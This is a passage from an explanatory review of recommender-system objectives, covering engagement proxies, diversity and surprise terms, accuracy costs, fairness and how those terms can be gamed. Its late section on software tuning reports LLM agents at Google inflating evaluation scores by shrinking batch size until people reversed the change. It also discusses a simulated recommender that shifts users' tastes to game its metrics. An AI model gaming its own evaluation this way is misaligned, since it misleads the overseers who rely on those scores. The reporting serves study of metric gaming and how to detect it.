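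Return visits are easier to count than survey answers and cover all users, but people may also come back out of habit. Behaviour within a visit can be just as ambiguous. In a small four-day study, *WatchLens* (2026) compared two lists of suggestions beside a video, one from the same category and one spread evenly over five categories. People shown the varied list went back to the home feed more often but left the platform at about the same rate. They may have found nothing they wanted in the list, or the list may have made them want something different.

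Some researchers use retention, the tendency of users to keep coming back, as the reward. *AURO* (2023) presents a reinforcement learning method that does this and tests it on a simulator and on film ratings. Such tests can show that a system increases retention as the simulator defines it, but not that retained users are better off.

Carvalho studied that question in a simulated society, where people in a network repeatedly play a game in which each can cooperate or cheat. Someone connected to a cheat may ask the recommender for a replacement. Carvalho counted these requests as engagement and the final share of cooperators as the benefit to society. A recommender that introduces people to more cheats can get more requests, because dissatisfied people keep asking.

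In one comparison, a simple rule that recommended only cooperators ended with 52 per cent cooperators and about 34,500 requests, while a rule standing in for an engagement maximiser ended with 6 per cent and about 71,500. In a small network of 30 people, however, about half still cooperated under the best recommender trained to maximise requests.

These simulations count requests rather than return visits, and nobody in them can stop using the recommender. Carvalho therefore let people switch recommenders by copying contacts who were doing better. The rule that recommended cooperators then spread from a tenth of the population to more than half, even when everyone else had started with the engagement rule. The engagement rule failed to spread when it started with a tenth of the population and the rest chose new contacts locally. So retention may be a better sign of value where people can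 compare services and leave. But people in the model can see who is better off, which is much harder with social media feeds.

### The comparison that is still missing

None of these live experiments compared overoptimisation with and without an added term. To do so, a platform would have to vary how strongly it optimises the proxy as well as whether it uses the term, and then survey users in every group. The results might look like these invented figures:

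| Recommender | Daily minutes | Satisfied users |
|---|---|---|
| Mild optimisation | 50 | 70% |
| Strong optimisation | 60 | 62% |
| Mild optimisation, with the term | 50 | 73% |
| Strong optimisation, with the term | 60 | 71% |

Stronger optimisation adds ten minutes with or without the term, but it lowers satisfaction by 8 points without the term and by only 2 with it, so the term limits overoptimisation. If satisfaction had instead fallen from 73 to 65 per cent with the term, users would have been happier with it at both levels of optimisation, but stronger optimisation would still have lowered satisfaction by the same 8 points.

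Watch time also affects how to interpret the result. If the last group had spent only 52 minutes a day on the service, the term might have protected users simply by weakening the optimisation, and the operator could perhaps have achieved the same by optimising less.

Chen and colleagues' experiment is like comparing two rows of this table, one with the term and one without, at the same level of optimisation. The surprise reward improved their enjoyment metric, but a comparison at one level can't show whether it would also have reduced the damage from optimising harder.

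## What does it cost in accuracy and engagement?

Recommenders usually become less accurate when operators add a diversity or surprise term, as Chen and colleagues found at Google. Some of this loss may come from how researchers measure accuracy, but the rest is real and affects some people more than others.

### Why a less accurate list can serve the user better

People use only a few of the items a service recommends. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* that accuracy metrics ignore this, which explains much of the apparent conflict between accuracy and diversity. A viewer with one free evening can watch one film, but the metrics count how many of the recommended films she would like, as if she were going to watch them all.

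Suppose a viewer wants a crime film tonight with probability 0.6 and a comedy with probability 0.4, and the service doesn't know which. She likes any given film of the genre she wants with probability 0.5, and never likes one of the other genre. The service can show her three films.

| List | Expected number she likes | Chance she likes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Three crime | 0.90 | 0.525 |
| Two crime, one comedy | 0.80 | 0.65 |
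| One crime, two comedy | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The three crime films are the most accurate choice, but none of them helps if she wants comedy. Replacing one with a comedy lowers accuracy by 11 per cent but makes her more likely to find something to watch. The third crime film helps only if she wants crime, dislikes the first two and likes the third, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.075. The comedy helps if she wants comedy and likes that film, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

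A service that maximised the chance of at least one good film would therefore vary its lists without any diversity term. Peng and colleagues worked out how varied a long list should be if the viewer will watch only the best film on it. The answer depends on how much films within a genre differ in value to her. Their formulas give these shares for the viewer in the example:

| Value of films in the genre she wants | Best share of crime films |
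|---|---|
| Each film either satisfies her or doesn't | 50% |
| Spread evenly between zero and a maximum | 55% |
| Exponential (very good films are rare) | 60% |
| Heavy tail (Pareto, exponent 2) | 69% |
| Very heavy tail (Pareto, exponent 1.2) | 92% |

The best list can even give more space to what fewer people want. More customers want milk than ice cream, but shops give ice cream more space because a small selection of milk satisfies nearly everyone who wants it, while tastes in ice cream are more specific.

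The argument weakens when the viewer uses more of the list. If she has time for two films, she likes 0.825 of them on average with the three crime films and 0.80 with the mixed list, so variety no longer helps. The argument also fails for short lists when one taste dominates. In this example, three crime films are the best choice once the probability that she wants crime exceeds 0.8. A very heavy tail in how much she values films has a similar effect, because one more crime film might be worth far more to her than all the others.

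Peng and colleagues also assume that the service knows how likely a viewer is to want each genre and to like each film. If the service treats a click as a sign that she likes a film, a mixed list only makes her more likely to click on something, not necessarily to like it.

Averages can hide poorly served users even when researchers set out to measure diversity. *Diversification as Risk Minimization* (Takehi, Diaz and Sakai, 2025) gives the example of a search for "jaguar". If 51 per cent of people want the car and 49 per cent want the animal, some standard diversity metrics give the highest score to a page showing only cars. Takehi and colleagues instead measure the average loss among the worst-served fraction $\beta$ of users. In the film example with $\beta = 0.4$, these are the people who want comedy, who get nothing from three crime films but have an even chance of a good film with the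 mixed list. In tests on web searches and film ratings, re-ranking by this measure reduced worst-case failures by up to 33 per cent and lowered average performance by about 2 per cent.

Test data can also exaggerate the loss of accuracy. *NEXT* points out that offline metrics reward systems for repeating past engagement and penalise new suggestions that follow sensibly from it. A user cannot have clicked on a video that the old system never showed her, so a test counts that video as a mistake even if she would have liked it.

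### Random novelty and recycled novelty

Live experiments avoid that problem, and some still show a loss in engagement. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a Google system that explored a pool of roughly ten million new videos. In an experiment covering a tenth of the pool and 6 per cent of user traffic, overall engagement fell by 0.05 per cent. The loss was also tiny in Besbes and colleagues' model of popular and niche items, at least when the operator was patient.

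Adding unfamiliar content to Taobao's short-video feed achieved little. In *From Waste to Discovery*, Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026) counted a category as a discovery if the feed had not shown it to the user in the previous 15 days. They first compared the ranker's predicted clicks with users' actual clicks. The ranker overpredicted clicks by 4% for familiar categories and 15% for unfamiliar ones, and by 24% when the service boosted unfamiliar items.

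Fan and colleagues' explanation is that the ranker has no record of how the user responds to an unfamiliar category, so it relies on how people who engage with that category usually respond. Suppose it predicts a 12 per cent chance of a click on an unfamiliar video and 11.5 per cent on a familiar one. With ratios of 1.15 and 1.04, the true chances are about 10.5 and 11 per cent, so the ranker puts the videos in the wrong order. Boosting multiplies the predicted scores, which probably accounts for part of the rise to 1.24.

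They then compared random unfamiliar items with items that the ranker had scored highly but never shown. Their system saves up to 200 of the best unshown candidates from each session and keeps them for 30 days. It removes those in categories the user has seen recently, then adds up to 1,000 of the remaining items to the candidate pool for the user's next request.

| Items added to the pool | Discovered categories | Video views |
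|---|---|---|
| Random unfamiliar items | +0.12% | −0.17% |
| High-scored unshown items, saved for 1 day | +0.55% | +0.02% |
| High-scored unshown items, saved for 30 days | +3.47% | +0.36% |

Only the 3.47 per cent increase was statistically significant. Completed views also rose significantly with the full system, by 2.62 per cent. The random items brought no measurable gain, but the small fall in views could easily be chance. The experiment could not show whether overestimation made the random items fail, because Fan and colleagues did not test a version with corrected predictions. They also did not report the ratio of predicted to actual clicks for the recycled items. However, users watched those items beyond a set time slightly more often than the platform's average, which suggests that the high scores were roughly right.

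Recycling limits the loss of accuracy and engagement by relying on the same engagement model that built the original feed, so it does not correct the proxy. A video about a celebrity quarrel that narrowly missed the feed would be an ideal candidate for recycling if its category was new to the user. The documentaries about the sea would not qualify, because the ranker underrates them. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the method has the same blind spots as the ranker.

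Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, found that the rankers at Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images, underestimated new items and overestimated old ones. A new item has no record of past engagement, so a ranker that depends heavily on such records will score it too low. At Taobao, the missing information was the user's history with a category, and the error was in the opposite direction. An operator therefore needs to know which way its ranker errs before deciding whether to boost unfamiliar items.

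Gudmundsson and colleagues reduced the losses from exploration by correcting the ranker's predictions. During training, they randomly hid items' engagement records so that the ranker would rely more on the items' content. They also adjusted its predictions separately for new items, and stopped exploring an item once it had succeeded or was clearly unlikely to. These and other changes since 2024 raised the number of times users saw new content by 350 per cent. To measure the benefit, they restricted one group of users to content that existed before the experiment and compared it with a group that also got new content. They removed some content at random from the second group's catalogue so that both catalogues were the same size. They report that the long-term gain in retention outweighed the short-term losses from exploring.

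### When more exploration stops helping

Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, tried to find the point beyond which exploration no longer helps a particular user. If $U_u$ is the utility of user $u$ and $E_u$ is the amount of exploration in her recommendations, she has reached saturation at level $E$ when

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[U_u \mid E_u = E]}{\partial E} \le 0.$$

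Saturation therefore begins as soon as a little more exploration stops raising her expected utility, even if it doesn't lower it.

Ayiku and colleagues used about a million film ratings by 6,040 MovieLens users and 19 million plays by 1,000 users of the music service Last.fm. On each dataset they ran four recommenders: a simple popularity list, a conventional model of users' tastes, a neural network, and a model based on the graph of users and items. None had an exploration term. They measured how varied the recommendations happened to be, using entropy over content clusters, and sorted them into bands from least to most varied. Their main measure of utility was how often the recommendations included the item the user consumed next.

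On Last.fm, the conventional model's success rate fell steadily as variety increased, while the neural network's rose at first and then levelled off. The graph model's success rate stayed close to zero. On MovieLens, the curves were flatter, with small gains that soon stopped. Users with short histories tended to reach saturation earlier on both datasets.

These results don't show that exploration caused the declines. A recommender may give more varied lists to people with unpredictable tastes, whose next choice would be hard to guess anyway. The utility measure is also a form of accuracy, so it undervalues variety for the reasons Peng and colleagues give.

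The method may also make users with short histories look less tolerant of exploration than they are. Ayiku and colleagues place a user's saturation point at the first band where utility doesn't rise. Suppose exploration has no effect on anyone, and every recommendation list has a 10 per cent chance of including the next item. A user with only two lists in each band has an 84 per cent chance of appearing saturated at the first step, mostly because neither band will often contain a success. For a user with 200 lists in each band, the chance is about 53 per cent.

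A live test of a curiosity term at an Asian video service provides better evidence that history matters, because it used random assignment rather than a comparison of existing lists. Li and Tuzhilin found that the term raised clicks, completed views and time spent more for people with longer and more recent viewing histories. It also raised the click rate of paying subscribers by an extra 1.24 percentage points. But the term uses a person's history to predict what will make them curious, so it may work badly for new users simply because it has too little data on them.

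### Who bears the cost

A service has the most to learn about new users, but they may have little patience with poor suggestions. Taobao's recycling system largely avoids this problem by leaving them out. It raised the share of unfamiliar content by 8.91 percentage points for the most active users and changed it by −0.03 points for the least active, who had too few saved candidates. Fan and colleagues leave these users to methods designed for people with little history.

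A diversity rule that treats everyone alike can disadvantage people with narrow tastes. In *PCap*, Yuan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) limited how many products from one category could reach the ranker on Facebook Marketplace. Their first version used one limit for buyers and a stricter one for everyone else. It raised product views by 0.31 per cent but did not significantly change clicks, conversations with sellers or visits.

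They then divided users into six groups by how varied their past clicks were, and adjusted the limit for each group. Looser limits for the two narrowest groups and tighter ones for the two broadest worked best. Compared with the first version, clicks rose by 0.23 per cent and visits by 0.17 per cent. Diversity on later pages of the feed fell by about 1 per cent for the two narrowest groups and rose by 0.25 per cent for the broadest, so some of the gain may have come from showing people less variety. However, a user may seem to have narrow tastes because the feed has shown her little variety, and a looser limit would then keep her feed narrow.

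Exploration can also be unfair because only some people get the failed experiments, while everyone benefits from what the service learns. Baek (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, showed that the policies with the smallest total loss divide it in the least fair way, exploring on the most disadvantaged groups when they can. This could happen in a feed if people who already get poor recommendations lose less from one more bad suggestion, since experimenting on them would then add the least to the total loss. Baek's alternative uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the groups' gains. Gains of 5 and 4 (product 20) would beat gains of 10 and 0 (product 0), although their total is lower.

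*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018) showed that a learning system can serve a minority worse when it also serves a majority, even if the same choices suit both groups. The average across all users could still improve, so an operator would have to measure each group separately to notice.

For creators, exploration moves attention from established work to new work. At Pinterest, the number of successful content providers rose by 99 per cent in a year. Gudmundsson and colleagues define success as a large enough share of all engagement, so the newcomers' gains must have reduced others' shares. They compared one year with the next, without a control group, so other changes may have contributed.

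If exploration reduces total viewing, creators lose on average the same percentage of engagement as viewers do, because all engagement goes to some creator. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) makes this point about experiments that split a catalogue between groups of users. The average does not show which creators lose, which depends on how the recommender divides viewers among them.

### Setting the weight from a cost curve

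An operator can choose the weight of an added term by trying several values at the same time on separate groups of users. Fan and colleagues used this method to choose the number of recycled items in the pool. Discovered categories rose by 0.02 per cent with 10 items, 2.69 per cent with 200, 3.47 per cent with 1,000 and 3.65 per cent with 2,000. They chose 1,000 because doubling it would have added only 0.18 percentage points. To show the full trade-off, the results would also need to include the change in engagement at each setting.

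Reading such a curve starts with discarding any weight that does worse than another on one measure and no better on the other. The remaining weights form the Pareto frontier, which *HiMARS* (2026) uses to balance accuracy and diversity. The invented figures below show why the operator also needs a measure of user value.

| Weight | Engagement (no term = 100) | Topics per user | Users glad of what they watched |
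|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 5.0 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 100.4 | 5.4 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 99.8 | 5.7 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 98.5 | 5.9 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 95.0 | 6.0 | 63% |

A weight of 0.1 beats having no term on both engagement and topics, and all four nonzero weights are on the frontier. The loss of engagement per extra topic grows with the weight, from 2 points between 0.1 and 0.2 to 6.5 points between 0.2 and 0.3 and 35 points between 0.3 and 0.5.

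An operator that wants the most engagement would choose 0.1. Yuan and colleagues set Facebook's limits similarly. They tested several combinations for a few days at a time, then narrowed the range around those with the best engagement. This is sensible if variety is meant to increase engagement, but it rules out any correction to the proxy that would lower engagement.

Another approach is to limit the loss. Pinterest applied a strict limit to every change, and Su and colleagues wanted to enlarge Google's catalogue of successful videos without giving up too much engagement. With a limit of 1 per cent, the operator in the example would choose a weight of 0.2. Going by the survey, the operator would choose 0.3, where the loss is 1.5 per cent. The survey also shows that 0.5 is too high, although it is on the frontier.

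The operator should draw separate curves for groups that may respond differently, such as new and long-standing users. It also needs to decide whether to measure variety in what people see or in what they consume. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), a study of news recommendations, found that entropy over publishers, a measure of variety, was 0.91 for the articles shown and 0.63 for those clicked on. Much of such a gap can arise because people click on far fewer articles than they see. When the study compared equal numbers of shown and clicked articles for each user, it no longer found a reliable narrowing across publishers.

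Letting users choose the setting avoids imposing one weight on everyone. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) describes a demonstration in which users could switch between standard and more varied recommendations. They clicked on 65.37 per cent of the standard ones and 62.07 per cent of the varied ones, and the paper concludes that diversity works best as an option under the user's control. The lower click rate doesn't show that the varied recommendations were worth less to the people who chose them, so an operator would still need to ask those users how much they valued the recommendations.

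## How can the added terms fail or be gamed?

Diversity and surprise terms are proxies too, so a system can raise them without benefiting users. Some failures come from the formula itself. For example, intra-list distance can score a list containing duplicates above one whose items are evenly spread. Others appear only once users, creators or automated tuning software respond to the term.

### Variety through changed tastes

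In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) simulated a recommender that deliberately limits what its user can see. It beat an ordinary recommender on both engagement and diversity by changing the user's tastes.

The simulation uses the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more the more often they encounter them. In a well-known case from 1968, someone attended a course at Oregon State University inside a black bag, and the other students were hostile at first but later became friendly. In a study of made-up products, each extra showing of a shape raised its rated attractiveness by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity.

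In the model, the user's taste at time $t$ is a list of numbers $\pi_t$, and each item is a list of numbers $v$. Her rating of an item is the inner product $\langle \pi_t, v \rangle$ plus some noise, so it is high when the item lies in the direction of her taste. After the recommender shows her item $v_t$, her taste becomes

$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma (v_t - \pi_t).$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, it moves a tenth of the way towards whatever she has just seen, whether or not she liked it.

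The ordinary recommender estimates her taste as $u_t$ and shows each item with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \langle u_t, v \rangle)$. This is the rule that the entropy bonus produces, with $\beta$ in place of $1/\alpha$. If tastes never change, no other rule achieves more entropy for the same average rating. The "persistent" recommender uses the same rule but leaves out every item that fails the condition

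$$\langle u_t - u_{t-1}, v \rangle > 0.$$

It therefore shows only items in the direction her taste has just moved.

Suppose the first number stands for cookery and the second for sport, and the system has correctly recorded a viewer's taste as (1, 0). It shows her a programme about athletes' diets at (0.6, 0.8), which moves her taste to (0.96, 0.08), a change of (−0.04, 0.08). A pure cookery programme at (1, 0) still matches her taste almost perfectly, but the recommender can't show it because its inner product with that change is −0.04, which fails the condition. The next programme has to lean further towards sport, and watching it will push her taste further in that direction.

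Over many rounds, her taste cycles through all the subjects. She watches a little of everything, so entropy is high, and each programme suits her taste at the time, so her ratings are high too. When Curmei and colleagues kept tastes fixed, the persistent recommender did worse than the ordinary one, but with $\gamma = 0.1$ it did better on both measures.

Entropy does not detect the manipulation because it depends only on the total watched on each subject. If a viewer watches 100 programmes, 25 on each of four subjects, the entropy is 2 bits whether she mixed the subjects throughout or became obsessed with each in turn. Her ratings of the programmes would not reveal the manipulation either, because she would judge them by the tastes the recommender had given her.

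Her viewing history would contain a clue, since entropy within each obsession is zero. But people also go through phases on their own. To tell these phases from ones the feed caused, an operator would need a comparison group whose feed does not push tastes onwards, and would have to ask both groups, before and after the experiment, what they want to watch.

Curmei and colleagues do not claim that their model fits real users, and the model treats seeing an item as consuming it. People also tire of things, and in one study listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in. When Curmei and colleagues added a pull back towards the user's original taste, her preferences shifted less. They also built the persistent recommender to manipulate, which no operator has to do. They worry that a real algorithm could raise engagement and diversity in a similar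 way without anyone noticing how.

A surprise reward that only checks recent history could favour rotating a user's existing interests over finding new ones. In Chen and colleagues' live system at Google, engagement counted four times as much if the topic was new to the user that week. Suppose a viewer has eight lasting interests and watches eight videos a day, each worth 1 before any bonus. A feed that mixes all eight interests every day scores 8, because no topic is new. A feed that covers one interest a day, in rotation, returns to each after a week's absence, so the first video each day scores 4 and the daily total is 11. The second feed scores higher even though it is narrower each day and introduces no new interests. Chen and colleagues do not report this behaviour, and a one-year window would make the reward much harder to exploit in this way.

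### Rewards for what nobody can predict

Researchers in reinforcement learning often give a system a curiosity bonus to make it explore. The simplest version rewards prediction error, the difference between what the system predicted and what happened. This works as long as errors shrink with experience. But if the system finds a source of pure noise, such as a television that changes channels at random, the errors and the bonus never shrink.

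*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this "noisy-TV problem" by putting such a television in a simulated maze. Learning slowed drastically, although some systems still learned to reach the goal reliably if they ran for long enough. According to the paper, the problem can arise even without randomness, because a weak model or missing information can make predictable events look like noise.

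A recommender could have the same problem. Suppose a system predicts whether a viewer will finish each video. She always finishes documentaries about the sea, and she finishes prank clips half the time, with no pattern. For each kind of video, the system estimates the probability that she will finish as (videos finished + 1) / (videos shown + 2), which starts at 0.5.

| Videos of that kind already shown | Average error, documentaries | Average error, prank clips |
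|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

A bonus for error would soon favour the prank clips, which have nothing left to teach the system. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, subtract the part of the error that no amount of training would remove:

$$\text{bonus} = \text{current error} - \text{error after unlimited training}.$$

For the clips, the bonus is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 from the start. For the documentaries, the second term is zero, so the bonus starts at 0.50 and shrinks as the system learns. The second term isn't known in advance, so a separate model learns to estimate it from the error that remains after each update. That model learns quickly because it only has to estimate how hard something is to predict, not what will happen. In a small simulated world with both predictable and random areas, this bonus produced more accurate predictions,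 and produced them sooner, than rewarding raw error or visits to unfamiliar places.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) says the first remedy researchers proposed was to reward a system when its prediction errors shrink. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) base this reward on the difference between the system's error and the error expected from its previous version. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the reward is zero exactly when the system has learned nothing. They tested it in mazes and video games, and none of this work used recommenders.

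Several recommender measures share this flaw. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, warns that novelty is as prone to it as prediction error. A popularity-based novelty score stays high as long as people keep uploading unwatched videos. Measuring distance from the user's history can also fail. Random high-dimensional vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so junk videos with meaningless descriptions would look surprising to everyone, even someone who had already seen hundreds of them.

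Bayesian surprise is much safer, because it measures how much the system's beliefs change. The research agenda defines learning progress with the same kind of formula. In Hasan and Bunescu's model, a rating becomes less surprising as the system's estimate of the reader's taste becomes more certain. If she rates sea stories at random and her ratings average zero, the surprise of a rating of 2 falls from 0.60 at the start to 0.02 after 99 other ratings. This protection depends on the model treating her taste as fixed. If the model assumes that tastes keep changing, its uncertainty never disappears and the objective keeps rewarding noise.

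The multiplicative surprise reward requires relevance, so it gives no reward for junk that users ignore. It still rewards the prank clips if viewers finish them and they count as surprising. A cap, like the one DIVER puts on its diversity reward in language-model training, limits the reward for noise but does not eliminate it.

Rewarding only learnable surprise can still reward a system for learning things that may not be worth acting on, such as that someone always clicks on celebrity quarrels. The bonus also depends on what the model is able to learn. Bhaskara and Wang accept that their bonus ignores errors the model is too limited to reduce, and they consider this an efficient use of its capacity. But if the model can't represent a viewer's tastes, they would look like random noise, and the recommender would stop exploring for her.

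An operator can look for this fault by plotting prediction error against the number of times the system has shown each kind of item. If the bonus stays high while predictions do not improve, the system is rewarding noise or something its model cannot learn.

### What creators make when novelty pays

The simplest way to game a diversity rule is to exploit how it defines diversity. X's feed lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, so the total for four posts that each score 0.80 falls from 3.20 to 1.925. An author could avoid this reduction by publishing the posts from four accounts. Extra accounts would also help an author stay under the follower limit for X's boost to new posts. Clusters of accounts that publish similar material at similar times would be a sign that someone is splitting posts this way.

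Creators can also change what they make. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, model producers who publish something new in every round and choose how much effort to put in. A producer earns 1 when the platform recommends them and pays a cost of effort to the power $c$ whether it does or not. The platform has to choose before it knows how good the new work is. It gives each of $P$ producers a probability of

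$$(1-\varepsilon) \times \text{share based on past quality} + \frac{\varepsilon}{P},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the proportion of recommendations it makes at random in order to explore.

Hu and colleagues proved that when many rounds remain, no producer's effort in equilibrium can exceed

$$\left(\eta\,(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\right)^{1/(c-1)}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how strongly past quality affects recommendations, and $\delta$ is the value of a recommendation next round relative to one now. With $c = 2$ and $\delta = 0.9$, the limit is $9\eta(1-\varepsilon)$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 0.90 without exploration and 0.72 if a fifth of recommendations are random. Standard algorithms lower the learning rate over time, and at 0.01 the limits fall to 0.09 and 0.072.

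In this model, slow learning is the main reason producers put in less effort, because one good video hardly changes a producer's future prospects. Random exploration reduces effort further by giving everyone the same traffic regardless of quality. The result is an upper limit, so it does not prove that effort falls by a fifth when exploration rises to a fifth.

Su and colleagues' experiment with reserved slots at Google is evidence against the idea that exploration lowers quality, since they think it led providers to make more videos that went on to succeed. Unlike the random share in the model, those slots showed each video only temporarily and to likely viewers. If exploration were lowering quality on a real platform, uploads would rise while the proportion that later succeeded without the extra exposure fell.

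Hu and colleagues' remedy is to stop recommending any producer whose work drops below a set standard. With ten producers and the same $c$ and $\delta$, a standard just under $\sqrt{0.9/10} = 0.3$ keeps effort at that level in every round but the last. If the standard is too high, producers prefer to be dropped. A more elaborate version sets individual standards that lead producers to specialise in different users. Both versions require the platform to assess the quality of everything producers publish, and a platform that used clicks to do this would drop producers for attracting too few clicks.

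*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) studies what creators choose to make videos about, leaving effort aside. In its "exposure game", each creator chooses the content that will get the most views from a fixed set of users. A user with tastes $c$ sees creator $i$'s item $s_i$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\langle c, s_i\rangle/\tau)$. The temperature $\tau$ plays the same role as the weight of an entropy bonus.

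Suppose half the users like only cookery, at (1, 0), and half like only sport, at (0, 1). Nine creators make programmes that appeal moderately to both groups, at (0.71, 0.71). A tenth creator can do the same or make pure cookery programmes.

| Temperature | Views from broad content | Views from pure cookery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 34% |
| 1 | 10% | 9% |

At the low temperature, the specialist gets 68 per cent of cookery fans' views and almost none of the sport fans'. At the high temperature, the specialist gets only 13 per cent of cookery fans' views, too few to make up for losing sport fans. Spreading recommendations more evenly has therefore made it less worthwhile to create something distinctive.

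Hron and colleagues proved that, at a high enough temperature, creators gain almost nothing by departing from content aimed at the average user. They also fitted recommenders to film ratings and music listening data, then let 10 or 100 simulated creators adjust their content to gain views. At a temperature of 1, the creators converged on the same kind of content. At lower temperatures, only small groups of them converged.

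The model assumes that creators know users' tastes, can place their content exactly where they want it, and are equally skilled. It also leaves out re-ranking for diversity, which would make copying others less profitable. Exploration that shows new cookery programmes mainly to cookery fans should do less harm than untargeted exploration, because specialist creators would still reach their audience.

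An ordinary live experiment is unlikely to detect these effects. Creators take time to adapt, and an operator can't easily assign different creators to different algorithms without restricting who sees their work. Hron and colleagues therefore propose simulating creators' responses before launching a change. After launch, an operator could track whether new uploads are becoming more alike, even if each user's feed still scores well for diversity.

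### When software tunes the recommender

Companies have begun to let language-model agents redesign their recommenders, which puts far more optimisation pressure on the measures used to judge changes. *RecEvolve*, by Pan, Rungta and colleagues (2026), describes agents at Google that propose changes, write the code, and train and evaluate the model. They completed 41 experiments in about two days. The best version raised NDCG, a standard measure of ranking accuracy, by 19.9 per cent. In live traffic, it raised user satisfaction by 3.77 per cent and a measure of unique content by 7.44 per cent.

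In a separate session, the agents inflated the model's scores by cutting the batch from about 8,000 examples to 1,000. The model learned by picking out the item a user had engaged with from a batch of other users' items, so a smaller batch left fewer wrong items to choose from. Suppose a model has a 99.9 per cent chance of ranking the right item above any single wrong one, independently each time. The same model will put the right item first in 0.03 per cent of batches of 8,000 and in 37 per cent of batches of 1,000.

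People noticed the shortcut and reversed the change. The system's published procedure accepts a change only if the main metric improves and the secondary metrics stay above a threshold. Secondary metrics offer little protection against this kind of shortcut if smaller batches make them easier too. Scoring the old and new models on the same fixed set of candidates would expose the shortcut.

In *Weight Coding*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent directly edit the weights of trained recommenders at Pinterest. For the main model, the agent's target was recall, the share of items users engaged with that appeared in the top ten. The researchers kept diversity and freshness out of this target and used them as checks, along with results for different kinds of engagement and the share of very popular items. They also withheld some days of data from the agent throughout.

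The best edited version raised recall by 15 percentage points. Across the tested versions, the number of different items in top-ten lists rose by 9 to 18 per cent, and the most popular 1 per cent of items took a smaller share. The agent was not optimising diversity, so these changes are better evidence of a real improvement than they would be if it had been. Freshness was a less independent check, because several versions, including the best one, contained an edit that pushed the model towards fresh items.

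Hou and colleagues also deliberately looked for loopholes. In one test, they made items' internal representations collapse, which should have made the model worse, but recall rose from 0.626 to 0.639. The evaluation counted only items that scored strictly higher than the right answer, so ties favoured the model. They changed the rule to count ties against the model.

When an added quantity becomes the target, recommendations can become more concentrated. In one attempt to steer exposure, a strong push towards products raised their share of top-ten lists from 0.26 to 39 per cent, but the share of the most popular 1 per cent of items also rose, from 10 to 42 per cent. The concentration showed up in a measure that was not being targeted.

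Offline checks did not settle how users would respond. In live tests on about 10 million users per version, all six versions tuned for overall engagement increased close-up views from the edited source, but saves fell in five of them. Products' share of the items shown by that source rose by between 34 and 159 per cent. A count of different items can't detect this shift, because ten different products still count as ten items. After the engineers changed the target to favour saves, saves rose by 8 to 11 per cent, but long clicks fell by 15 to 25 per cent. Some of the gains were drawn from Pinterest's other sources, because the ranker favoured items from the edited one.

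A diversity check can also measure the wrong kind of variety. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, trained a language model at Alibaba to suggest improvements to recommenders, using a second model to predict which suggestions would work. During training, measures of variety in wording changed by only 2 to 8 per cent, but measures of variety between families of methods worsened by 18 to 29 per cent as the suggestions increasingly came from a few families. Predicted success rose on the training tasks and fell slightly on new ones.

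More accurate predictions made the narrowing worse. As the second model's accuracy at comparing suggestions rose from 55 to 83 per cent, the share of suggestions from the most common family rose from 49.1 to 62.5 per cent. Zou and colleagues responded by lowering the rewards for suggestions from families that usually score well, except for the best suggestion from each family. These were suggestions to engineers, but a feed could narrow unnoticed in the same way if its diversity score depended on titles and videos with different titles were all of the same kind.

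### Diversity as a target and as a check

Adding diversity to the objective is the direct way to increase it, but a higher diversity score is then weak evidence that users are better off. A diversity metric kept out of the objective can still help detect a bad change. It can only block that change, though, and does not make the recommender show a viewer something new, such as her first documentary about the sea. Exploration cannot be only a check, because a recommender that lacks information about its users has to explore to get it.

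An operator can reward one measure and monitor a different one. For example, it could reward engagement with new topics and monitor variety within each day, which would fall if the system began rotating old interests to collect the reward. The two measures should not share clusters or distances, because the same error could then distort both. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the surprise reward raised topic diversity without targeting it, but surprise and diversity were both measured using topic clusters, so they were not independent evidence.

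Repeated use also weakens a check. If a harmful change has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 such changes passes is 64 per cent. Pinterest's agent evaluated more than 2,000 kinds of edit and about 190,000 candidates in its searches, so the engineers did not use the reserved days to guide its work. They acknowledge that this does not rule out errors common to all the days.

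The optimiser must also be unable to alter the check. Google's agents could make their own test easier or harder by changing the batch size. Creators on a social media service can open new accounts, and the persistent recommender could change the tastes its user judged it by. If the operator asks users beforehand what they want from a service, it has a record that later recommendations cannot change. However, some users will have changed their minds for good reasons by the time anyone compares that record with what they watched.
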